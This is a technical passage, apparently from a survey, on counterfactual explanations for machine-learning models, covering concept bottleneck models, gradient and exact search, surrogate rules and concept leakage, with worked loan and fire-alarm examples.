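*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that encodes the input *x* as a list of numbers, *z*, predicts concepts *c* from *z*, and predicts the class *y* from *c* alone. When a user asks for another class, *y′*, an additional network uses *z*, *c*, *y* and *y′* to produce a second list, *z′*. The same concept predictor turns *z′* into altered concepts, *c′*, and the same class predictor classifies them.

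All the parts train together, with a randomly chosen *y′* for each example. Training maximises

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(c \mid z)] + \log p(y \mid c) + \lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(y' \mid c')] \\
&- \lambda_2 D[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)] - \lambda_4 D[q(z' \mid \alpha)\,\|\,p(z' \mid z,c,y)] \\
&- \lambda_5 D[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z' \mid \alpha)] - \lambda_6 D[p(z)\,\|\,p(z' \mid z,c,y)]
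\end{aligned}
$$

Here α stands for *z*, *c*, *y* and *y′* together, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two probability distributions become more different. Each λ weights its term. The first line rewards correct concepts, the correct class, and altered concepts that get the requested class. The second keeps *z* and *z′* close to their prior distributions, which do not depend on the input or the requested class. The third keeps the counterfactual close to the original by comparing the distributions of *z* and *z′*, so it only indirectly limits the number of concepts that change.

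A CF-CBM can change related concepts together, which is an advantage over inverting literals one at a time. DCR's procedure can remove a digit from an image but can't put another in its place. A CF-CBM generates all the altered concepts from the same *z′*, so it can learn that one digit replaces another.

### How good the proposals are

Dominici and colleagues tested CF-CBMs on MNIST-Addition, CUB and dSprites, a set of simple shapes with seven concepts. They compared them with four existing methods, which they adapted to search for altered concepts in a standard concept model. BayCon and C-CHVAE try many candidates for each input, while VAE-CF and VCNet generate a counterfactual directly, as CF-CBMs do. The table gives the validity of the proposals as a percentage:

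| Method | dSprites | MNIST-Addition | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayCon | 100.0 | 94.6 | 66.2 |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 |
| VAE-CF | 100.0 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| VCNet | 100.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 |
| CF-CBM | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The lead is largest on CUB, which has 118 concepts and 200 species. CF-CBMs took a few seconds to generate counterfactuals there, about as long as VAE-CF and VCNet, while the iterative methods took up to a few hours.

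To measure closeness, the researchers counted the changed concepts and compared the average with the smallest number of changes needed to reach a real example of the requested class. CF-CBMs were the closest or nearly the closest to this number on every dataset. The measure compares only averages, so too many changes for some inputs can cancel out too few for others. The researchers use "proximity" to mean similarity to training examples, not to the original input, and CF-CBMs did well on it across all three datasets. As another measure of plausibility, they used the overlap between the altered concepts and those of real examples. On dSprites, CF-CBMs scored 25 percentage points higher on this measure than BayCon and VCNet.

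The comparison doesn't include an exact search, although the class predictor is simple enough to allow one. The predictor is a linear layer, which adds up a weight for each concept, so a solver like those used for tree ensembles could find the smallest set of changes. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't guarantee finding the smallest set. But an exact search would need its own plausibility constraint, or it might propose an image with two digits in the same place.

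Training the generator jointly with the model it explains also changes that model. In a version of dSprites where colour usually matched the class, changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on a standard model's predictions, about as much as changing the shape. Joint training reduced the effect of colour to 0.02 and increased the effect of shape. This helps a developer building a new model, but adding a generator to an existing model would not have the same effect.

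### Comparing the two designs

Suppose the class predictor of a CF-CBM calculates "yellow − 2 × green + soft" and predicts "ripe" if the result is above 0. The yellow, soft banana from the earlier example scores 2. Inverting "yellow" lowers the score to 1, and inverting "soft" as well lowers it to 0, which changes the prediction but leaves a banana with no colour. Adding "green" alone also lowers the score to 0. This is the smallest change that alters the prediction, but it makes the banana both yellow and green.

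If the unripe bananas in the training data were green and hard, the generator would probably propose a banana that is green, not yellow and not soft. This banana scores −2 and looks like a real fruit. But the proposal doesn't show which changes were necessary to flip the decision, so a reader could conclude that softness mattered. The generator may have changed "soft" only because green bananas in the data are usually hard.

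Both rules in CMR's memory contain "not green", so "green" is enough to rule out "ripe", whatever the other concepts are. But the memory doesn't record which combinations of concepts occur in real bananas.

A program can reduce the difference by restoring the generator's changes one concept at a time and running the class predictor again after each, as in the first pass of Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm. Here, the banana would still be classified as unripe after "soft" returned to its original value, and even after "yellow" did too. This test shows which changes the decision needed, but not why the generator proposed the others.

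### Filling in the rest of the input

Both designs can change the concepts without producing an input that matches them. This matters most for CMR, whose selector usually responds to the input itself. Two methods from 2026 generate some of what is missing. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* trains a generative model for each concept that samples the internal representation the concept might have had for the same input if it had been absent instead of present, or the reverse. This would give a model like DCR a new embedding to go with the new truth degree, although the method samples each concept's representation separately.

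In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a program inverts the chosen concepts, and a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, generates a whole image to match. Running CMR on that image could answer a question the memory doesn't settle, such as whether a banana that isn't yellow still counts as ripe. The answer would apply to that image as a whole, including any other details the diffusion model had changed.

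## How gradient search and surrogate rules produce counterfactuals for black boxes

When a model has no explicit rules to search, a program can adjust the input until the decision changes, or it can fit rules to the model's outputs and derive counterfactuals from those rules.

### Following the slope of the score

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on fixed data. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, fixing the weights and adjusting the input. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a wanted score *y′*, they look for an altered input *x′* that solves

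$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term is the prediction error, and *d* is the distance from the original input. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely a feature's values spread around their median. The weight λ sets how much the error counts relative to the distance. The program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

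Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with a logistic model, which adds up the features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\frac{\text{income}-\text{debt}}{10}-3\Big)$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, meaning anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30. The applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20 scores 0.23. Let the median absolute deviation be 10 for income and 5 for debt, the target score be 0.6, and λ be 10.

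Raising the income by one unit of distance, or 10, costs 1. It also reduces the error term, at a rate that starts at

$$2\lambda\,(y'-f)\,f(1-f) = 20 \times 0.369 \times 0.178 \approx 1.31$$

The benefit exceeds the cost by 0.31, so the search raises the income. One unit of debt is only 5, so cutting the debt by one unit has half the effect. The benefit of that cut, 0.66, is less than its cost of 1, so the search leaves the debt at 20.

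A gradient step moves the income in proportion to the net benefit. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the income by 0.31 units, from 38 to 41.1, and the score reaches 0.29. The net benefit is then 0.27, so the next step takes the income to 43.9 and the score to 0.35. The steps keep shrinking until the income settles at about 45.5, where the net benefit reaches zero. The score there is 0.39, so the bank would still refuse the applicant, and λ has to rise. With a λ of 100, the best income is 53.2, again with the debt unchanged. The bank would have approved the applicant at 50, and the extra 3.2 comes from aiming for a score of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

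The debt stayed the same because this distance penalizes a small change at the same rate per unit as a large one. A squared distance barely penalizes small changes, so it tends to spread them over all the features. In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues found that counterfactuals generated with this distance left all five students' grade-point averages unchanged, while those generated with squared distances altered every one.

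### Searching for several counterfactuals at once

Someone who can't earn more gains nothing from learning that an income of 53 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, for example by keeping the different answers that repeated searches produce. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the loss. Their method, DiCE, searches for *k* altered inputs *c*₁ to *c*ₖ together and minimises

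$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i,x) - \lambda_2\det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The new part is the determinant of *K*. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose DiCE has found that the loan applicant could have an income of 60 with the same debt. It could add a near-copy with an income of 61, or a different option with an income of 48 and a debt of 8. DiCE averages the distance over the features, so the near-copy is only 0.05 away from the first counterfactual, which gives a determinant of 0.09. The different option is 1.8 away, which gives a determinant of 0.87. But it also requires larger changes, which raises the average distance from the applicant from about 1.13 to 1.4. With equal weights,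 the gain in diversity outweighs this increase in distance. DiCE would choose the near-copy if λ₂ were less than about a third of λ₁.

Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared error, which, with a target of 1, favors further changes even after the decision has changed. When the wanted outcome is approval, their hinge loss is max(0, 1 − logit *f*), where the logit is the total before the model converts it into a score. This loss is 0 once the score reaches about 0.73, so further changes don't reduce it. In the loan example, the loss reaches 0 when income exceeds debt by 40, which leaves a safety margin of 10.

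DiCE starts from random values and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. The number of changed features is hard to optimise this way, so DiCE leaves it out of the loss and reduces it afterwards by modifying the counterfactuals it finds.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about bail, income and credit. To estimate what people could learn from a set of counterfactuals, they gave each nearby input the class of the most similar example in the set. These guesses matched the model's predictions about as often as LIME's did, even though LIME fits its surrogate specifically to approximate the model near an input. The procedure assumes that people extrapolate rationally from the examples, which they may not do in practice.

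### Why a tree has no slope to follow

The loan tree's decision is the same at an income of 38 as at 39, so its slope there is zero. At 40 the decision jumps, and the slope is undefined. A gradient search that starts at 38 therefore has no direction to follow. The same is true of a forest, because its votes change only at thresholds.

FOCUS, a method for tree ensembles, makes the trees smooth before it searches. It replaces each split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Parmentier and Vidal mention this approach as one way to deal with models that have no gradients. The question "is income above 40?" then has an answer such as σ(0.2 × (income − 40)), which is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.40 at an income of 38. If *A* is the answer to "is income above 40?", *B* to "is debt at most 15?" and *C* to "is income above 70?", the loan tree's smoothed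 score is

$$A \times \big(B + (1-B)\times C\big)$$

This score has a slope everywhere, so a gradient search can raise it. But the smoothed tree is a different model. For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 16, *A* is 0.98, *B* is 0.45 and *C* is 0.12, which gives a score of 0.51. The smoothed tree approves this applicant, while the real tree rejects them because their debt is above 15 and their income is at most 70.

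Steeper curves would make the smoothed model match the original tree more closely, but they would also leave gradient search with almost no slope to follow. At an income of 38, the slope falls from 0.048 to 0.0002 when the factor rises from 0.2 to 5. The program therefore has to use an intermediate steepness and check each counterfactual against the original tree. The exact searches for tree ensembles need neither step, but they can take much longer on large forests.

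### Counterfactuals that nobody could use

The same kind of search can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. With a suitable measure of distance, this is also what a counterfactual search does, and they call it "a counterfactual by a different name".

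Such changes can be invisible because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a model sums 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the total by 10, which is enough to take a logistic score from below 0.01 to above 0.99. The altered image is a valid counterfactual, since it is close to the original and the model classifies it differently, but a person learns nothing from it that they could recognise or act on.

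Wachter and colleagues' informal explanation is that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that counterfactuals won't be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that space better. Their law-school example has a similar problem. The data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

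Most remedies limit which inputs the search can consider. For the law-school data, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the closer counterfactual. With the distance in the formula above, the closer counterfactual changed race to white for both Black students and left it unchanged for the three white students. This is evidence that the model's treatment of those two Black students depends on race. But as they stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the decision depends on the input.

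For a model that predicts diabetes, they kept each value within the range found in the training data. DiCE lets users set such ranges or list the features that may change. Mothilal and colleagues also propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal constraints, such as one that raises a person's degree but lowers their age.

Limits on single features can't exclude every unrealistic input, because ordinary values can form an unrealistic combination. A plausibility model, such as the isolation forest used with exact search, scores the features together. A gradient search can include one, but this adds another term to balance against distance and prediction error.

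### Where the search starts

A gradient search can stop at a point that is better than everything nearby but worse than a point further away. This happens even in the two-feature loan model. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 20 has a score of 0.10. With a λ of 10 and a target of 0.6, raising the income would initially reduce the error term by 0.90 per unit but add 1 per unit to the distance term. A search that starts from the applicant's own values therefore stays there, with a loss of 2.50. At an income of 45.5 the loss is only 2.19, but the search can't get there without passing through points with a higher loss.

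Raising λ solves the problem here because the score rises steadily with income. But a neural network's score can rise and fall several times, and raising λ doesn't remove the dips. Wachter and colleagues therefore start each search from several random inputs and keep the best result. Parmentier and Vidal object that heuristic searches are still sensitive to where they start, so the same person can get different explanations at different times. An exact search avoids this, except when several counterfactuals are equally close, because the minimum distance it finds doesn't depend on a starting point.

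A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Suppose a bank's network lowers the score slightly as a favoured applicant's income rises from 38 to 39, then raises it steeply until the bank approves them at 40. A search starting from 38 would follow the slope away from the dip and might end at a distant counterfactual, such as paying off a large debt. A search starting from 39.5 would reach approval almost at once. An auditor who always starts from the recorded income would see equally distant counterfactuals for every group, while the bank could tell its favoured applicants to report a slightly higher income.

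Random starting points make this harder to hide, because one of them may land on the far side of the dip. A developer could still hide it, especially when there are many features and the developer knows how the auditor chooses the starting points. An exact search would find the approval at 40, because it doesn't rely on slopes.

### A comparison with exact reasoning

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which come with a proof of the new decision, with three methods that return only a counterfactual example. They used the same 3,755 predictions from XGBoost ensembles and small neural networks as in their other experiments. One method, Growing Spheres, samples points in ring-shaped layers around the input. In the table, a result is verified if the model gave it a new class and its values lay within the range of the data.

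| Model | Method | Verified | Average features changed | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Conjunctive | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Neural network | DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Neural network | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Neural network | Wachter | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| XGBoost | Conjunctive | 100% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| XGBoost | DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
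| XGBoost | Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 |

The large gap between Wachter's method and the logical one depends heavily on the measure. The logical method undoes changes until it can't undo any more, so it changes few features. Wachter's method minimises the total scaled distance, and a small change to every feature can be a good answer by that standard. Ignatiev and colleagues make this point and warn against reading the results as a general ranking.

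The comparison doesn't test gradient search on either XGBoost or the neural networks. XGBoost has no useful gradients, so the original version of Wachter's method could not have worked on it. The researchers instead used *create_counterfactual*, a function in the Python library mlxtend that uses only the model's predictions. They used the same function for the neural networks, which do have gradients. DiCE usually relies on gradient-based optimisers such as Adam, according to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), but here it drew 1,000 random samples and then reduced the number of changes. Growing Spheres also works by sampling.

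Several details of the set-up probably increased the number of changes attributed to Wachter's method. The search started from a random example of the wanted class, which may differ from the original input in every feature, so it had to move each value back to the original. It also aimed for a probability of 1, and Mothilal and colleagues criticise such targets for encouraging large changes. Finally, an optimiser that works with decimals rarely restores a value exactly. In an example from mlxtend's documentation, the search changes one measurement of a flower from 0.4 to 0.40000002. By a strict count, all four measurements have changed, although the documentation describes only one as changing substantially.

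The results for individual datasets fit this explanation. On the neural networks, Wachter's method changed an average of 59.4 of the 60 features in a sonar dataset and 29.3 of the 30 in a breast-cancer dataset. The logical method changed only two or three features in the same datasets, so it would be surprising if the networks' decisions depended on nearly every feature.

Of the 398 unverified results for neural networks, 190 came from one dataset, threeOf9. The search may still have changed the decision in some of these cases, because a result could fail for lying outside the range of the data even if the model gave it the wanted class.

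DiCE provides a closer comparison because it tries to change few features. On average it changed nearly as few features as the logical method, and it changed fewer for a neural network trained on the promoters dataset of DNA sequences (4.2 compared with 6.1). This is possible because the logical method's set of changes need not be the smallest one. The procedure also favored DiCE somewhat, since the researchers ran it for every alternative class and kept the result with the fewest changes.

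### The guarantee doesn't depend on readable rules

DiCE provides no proof that the new decision will hold when other features vary. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained such proofs for both the trees and the neural networks, even though the networks have no rules.

Each network had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 neurons. The neurons were ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and 24 neurons have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. The researchers gave each neuron a yes-or-no variable and passed the problem to a MILP solver, which, as with tree ensembles, doesn't have to try every pattern. The longest search for a conjunctive explanation took 28 seconds.

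These networks had between 273 and 1,121 adjustable parameters. Wachter and colleagues' law-school network had 941 weights, and they considered even that hard to explain to anyone. A solver can therefore prove facts about a network that no person could read. The explicit rules in trees and rule lists can make the proof easier to compute and follow, but the guarantee comes from reasoning about every input the explanation covers. The experiment doesn't show how far this extends to larger networks, where the number of patterns can double with each extra neuron.

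The same reasoning can add a guarantee to a counterfactual from any source. Ignatiev and colleagues took the examples from the other three methods and computed an abductive explanation for each, a set of feature values that guarantees the new class. For DiCE's examples, these explanations left about 57% of features free for XGBoost and 22% for the neural networks, as many as the conjunctive explanations did.

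However, the set of features that guaranteed the new class left out at least one feature DiCE had changed in 22.6% of its XGBoost examples and 9.2% of its neural-network examples. Someone could then be advised to change three features when only two are in the set. For Wachter's method on XGBoost, the set left out at least one changed feature in 99.2% of cases and about half of them on average, so many of that method's changes were not needed to guarantee the new class.

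### Rules fitted to a black box

When exact reasoning isn't feasible, a program can fit simple rules to a black box and reason about those instead. LORE, a method by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, fits a decision tree to the black box's behaviour near one input. As Mothilal and colleagues describe it, the method then traces the tree's paths to produce explanations. The input's path gives a rule for the decision, and paths to leaves with another class give counterfactual rules, which state what would have to be different.

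Suppose the bank's logistic model is a black box that approves people whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30. To explain its decision about the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20, a program asks it about six similar people:

| Income | Debt | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 18 | Reject |
| 42 | 20 | Reject |
| 46 | 18 | Reject |
| 50 | 16 | Approve |
| 54 | 20 | Approve |
| 58 | 22 | Approve |

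A surrogate tree that tests only whether income is above 48 matches the black box on all six people and on the applicant. Its rule for the applicant is "if income is at most 48, reject", and the counterfactual rule is "if income is above 48, approve". But if the applicant earned 49, their income would exceed their debt by only 29, and the black box would still reject them. The counterfactual is therefore wrong about the black box, even though the tree matches it on the whole sample.

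The program can catch this with one query. It gives the black box an income of 49 and a debt of 20, and when the result is a rejection, it tries higher incomes until it reaches 50. It could also add the failed case to the sample and refit the tree.

Querying the black box to check the surrogate's counterfactuals can't reveal any that the surrogate missed. The applicant could also get the loan by reducing the debt to 8, but the tree has no rule about debt, so a program that relies on the tree won't try this. Someone who reads the tree could conclude that debt has no effect on the decision, although in the black box a pound of debt counts as much as a pound of income.

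One query also cannot confirm a whole rule. If the program checks an income of 55 with the applicant's debt of 20, the black box approves it, and the rule "income above 48: approve" appears correct. The rule is still wrong for an income of 49, and for anyone with an income of 55 and a debt of 26. Checking more points makes such errors easier to find, but ruling them out requires the exact reasoning that the surrogate was meant to avoid. Mothilal and colleagues say that explanations from surrogates "lie" about the model, and that counterfactual examples are always truthful because they report the model's own outputs. This is true of an example that the program has checked, but not of a general rule drawn from it.

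### Rules for time series

Surrogate rules are especially attractive for time series, such as heart recordings or sensor readings, where an input can have thousands of values and no single value means much to a reader. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) builds rules from the outputs of other explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, which score each value by its contribution to the prediction. PHAR selects the most important moments and turns them into conditions such as "the reading at step 40 is between 0.2 and 0.5".

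Each rule has a coverage, which is the share of inputs that meet its conditions, and a confidence, which indicates how reliably those inputs get the predicted class. Different explainers can produce overlapping or conflicting rules for the same series, so PHAR can merge them into one. Its strategies include taking the union or intersection of the rules and weighting them by confidence, coverage and length. Mozolewski and colleagues report that PHAR performs about as well as Anchor, a method that searches for rules directly, and that PHAR handles long series better.

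PHAR looks for short segments where changing the values does not change the prediction, which Mozolewski and colleagues call semi-factual reasoning. A semi-factual has the form "even if this had been different, the decision would have been the same". PHAR's rules are therefore not counterfactual rules, because knowing that a prediction stays the same when values change within an interval doesn't show what would happen outside it.

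Suppose a classifier labels 80% of heart recordings as normal, and a rule for "normal" covers 30% of the recordings with 95% confidence. Recordings that meet the rule and get the label then make up 28.5% of the total. The other 51.5% labelled normal must come from the 70% that break the rule, so about 74% of the recordings that break the rule are still labelled normal. A counterfactual made by negating the rule's conditions would therefore usually be wrong.

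A program could still use the rule to choose which readings to change. It could move the readings in the important segment outside their intervals, run the classifier, and keep the altered series if the label changes. It would also need to adjust the neighbouring readings, since a sudden spike at step 40 might change the label only because no real recording looks like that.

Other surrogate methods for time series do produce counterfactual rules. Mozolewski and colleagues describe one called LIMREF, which explains forecasts. It finds series similar to the one being forecast, generates artificial variations of them, and records the forecasting model's prediction for each. It then derives rules from these predictions, including counterfactual rules that can help people adjust a forecast. As with LORE, the rules summarise the model's behaviour on a sample, so a counterfactual for a particular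 series still has to be checked against the forecasting model.

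## Whether rule-guided counterfactuals reflect the model's reasoning

A program can check any counterfactual example by running the model on it, whether or not it used rules to find it. The case for using the rules is that they are supposed to show how the model reached its decision. Barbiero and colleagues, for example, write that the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) gives users "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to class. Suppose a model classifies a fruit as a banana by the rule "not round and yellow". The argument that a counterfactual from this rule is faithful has four premises:

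1. The model computes its output by executing the rule.
2. Inverting the right literals, such as "yellow", therefore changes the output.
3. Each literal means what its name says, so "yellow" is about the fruit being yellow.
4. The model would use the same rule if the fruit really had another colour.

If all four premises are true, the model would not have classified the fruit as a banana had it not been yellow. A program can check two of them, the execution and the inversion, with arithmetic alone. The other two connect that arithmetic to actual fruit and are much harder to check.

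### Whether the model executes the rule

A plain decision tree, by definition, classifies inputs by applying its rules. Each literal in a rule is a test on the input, so inverting a literal means changing the input. The program still has to find the right literals to invert, because breaking the applied rule may only lead to another rule with the same class. Running the tree on the changed input shows whether the class has changed.

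A surrogate fails at the start, because the black box never executes the surrogate's rule, even when its counterfactual turns out to be valid.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a model of the form *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* predicts the concepts from the input and *f* predicts the class from the concepts. The input affects the predicted class only through the concepts.

DCR and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) also execute a rule on the concepts, but they use further information from the input to generate or choose it. The rule is therefore only part of the calculation. Barbiero and colleagues use DCR's rules to diagnose errors. In one XOR example, DCR applied the correct rule, but its prediction differed from the label, which turned out to be wrong. In several Trigonometry examples, the encoder had predicted the wrong concepts, and DCR had built its rules around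 them. The rules showed where the errors entered the calculation, but not why the encoder made them.

As long as DCR's rule stays fixed, a program can calculate exactly how inverting a literal affects the score and immediately check whether the class changes.

### When a concept carries more than its name says

Suppose a camera-based fire alarm should go off if an image shows smoke or flames. Its concept encoder gives "smoke" these truth degrees:

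- 0.9 if there is smoke, with or without flames
- 0.4 if there are flames but no smoke
- 0.1 if there is neither

If a truth degree above 0.5 counts as smoke, the encoder is always right about smoke. But the truth degree also differs between flames and an empty room, so the model can learn the rule "if the truth degree of smoke is above 0.25, sound the alarm". This rule is also always right, although it never uses the concept "flames".

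In an image with both smoke and flames, a program inverts "smoke" from 0.9 to 0.1, and the alarm stops. The explanation would be "if there had been no smoke, the alarm would not have gone off". This is false, because given an image with flames alone, the encoder would produce 0.4 for "smoke" and the alarm would sound. The explanation is wrong even though the model executed its rule, the inversion changed the output, and both the concept and the alarm were accurate.

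The extra information in the number 0.4 is leakage, which is information about the class that a concept's representation carries beyond the named concept. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced it to soft concepts, which the model represents with continuous numbers instead of yes or no. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the more general point that a component that can predict a concept may encode more than that concept.

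Rounding every truth degree to 0 or 1 would prevent this leakage, since 0.4 and 0.1 would both become 0. But the encoder might still predict "smoke" from the wrong evidence, such as a grey sky. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) looked for this problem with methods that highlight the parts of an image a prediction depends on, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

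More recent models have improved on this only partly. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took about 26,000 images in which people had outlined the region showing each of 18 attributes, and compared these outlines with the regions that the models' concepts responded to. In an existing model with a concept accuracy of 86%, about 39% of the highlighted area lay inside the outline. Their own model, designed to respond to the correct regions, reached 45%. These figures are approximate because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, highlighting methods are coarse and can misrepresent a model. They still give little reason to assume that an accurate concept responds to the property it names.

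If a plain tree's features are recorded facts, its literals carry no hidden information. "Income above 40" refers only to the income field. Income may be correlated with other things, such as age, but that correlation exists in the data. A surrogate's literals can be just as clear, but their clarity gives no information about the black box.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the predicted concept with the true one. For concept *i*, with the true value *c*, the predicted value *ĉ* and the class *y*, the concepts-task leakage is

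$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*H* is the uncertainty about the class, and *I* is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the fire alarm example, suppose smoke and flames are independent and each appears in half the images. Knowing whether there is smoke removes 38% of the uncertainty about the alarm, while knowing the encoder's number for smoke removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts share with how much the true ones share.

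Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task with the same structure as the alarm, in which the class is 1 if either of two concepts is present. The training objective weighted concept accuracy against class accuracy. When the weight on the concepts was low, the predicted values for the first concept resembled the class more than the concept itself.

They then compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate but leaked different amounts. To show the difference, they replaced every predicted concept value with the true one and measured the class accuracy again. The last column below shows how far this accuracy fell short of that of the same type of class predictor trained on the true concepts.

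| Dataset | Concept representation and weight | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Truth degree, 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | Logit, 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logit, 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Logit, 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Truth degree, 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
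| 3dshapes | Truth degree, 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

A logit is the unbounded number from which a model computes a truth degree, so it has more room for extra information. The most striking results come from the 3dshapes models, where the encoder in the last row already classified every concept correctly, to the precision given. Correcting the concepts therefore only replaced values such as 0.8 with 1, yet this ruined the predictions. A counterfactual that inverts a concept changes the same numbers much more, and readers could not detect the problem from either accuracy figure.

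Across eight dataset configurations, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The measure is therefore useful for comparing versions of a model, but it cannot show whether a particular counterfactual is right.

Corrections are an imperfect test too. Parisini and colleagues point out that a poor result proves leakage, but leakage can still be present when the result is good. They also find leakage in Concept Embedding Models, which supplied the embeddings and truth degrees for DCR on the datasets with labelled concepts. In DCR, extra information in an embedding affects the roles and relevances, so it can change the rule while every literal in the rule looks reasonable.

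A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both measures to four types of concept model, with one training run each. Three had concepts-task leakage between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A counterfactual about those concepts could therefore be irrelevant to the decision.

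All these measures are estimates because nobody can directly observe what a number encodes. Makonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore built artificial data in which the class depends partly on the true concepts and partly on input features that the concepts omit. They control the amount of leakage by varying how much those features contribute.

### Whether some leakage is harmless

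Leakage often arises because the concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the biopsy image contains any sign of spread, the model can improve its recommendations by encoding that information in the number for tumour grade. The counterfactual "With a lower grade, the model would have recommended surgery" might then describe the effect of the cancer's spread.

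Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, draws a different lesson from incomplete concepts. A model can't recognise reptiles reliably if "scales" is missing from its concepts and it has no other access to that information. Complete sets of concepts are rare, so he argues that a ban on leakage would leave most concept models too inaccurate to use. He proposes to control the leakage instead. Each concept's representation should have a part that corresponds to the concept and a separate residual, *R*, for everything else. The leakage is benign if

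$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residual to contain all the information about the class *Y* that the input *X* provides beyond the true concepts *C*. The second, localisation, requires the part for concept *i* to contribute as much information about the class as the true concept does, given the others.

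To encourage this, he added a term to the training objective that penalises wrong predictions after every concept is set to its true value. He tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional, unnamed numbers through which information could leak. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

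The leaky model also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the low-leakage model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's class predictor. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, although the leaky model had 522 inputs in total. The lists from two separately trained copies of the low-leakage model shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

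This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make the concepts meaningless. Keeping the extra information separate from the concept is also clearly better than mixing it into the concept's own number, as the fire alarm does. If the alarm had a separate number for flames, its smoke number could represent smoke alone.

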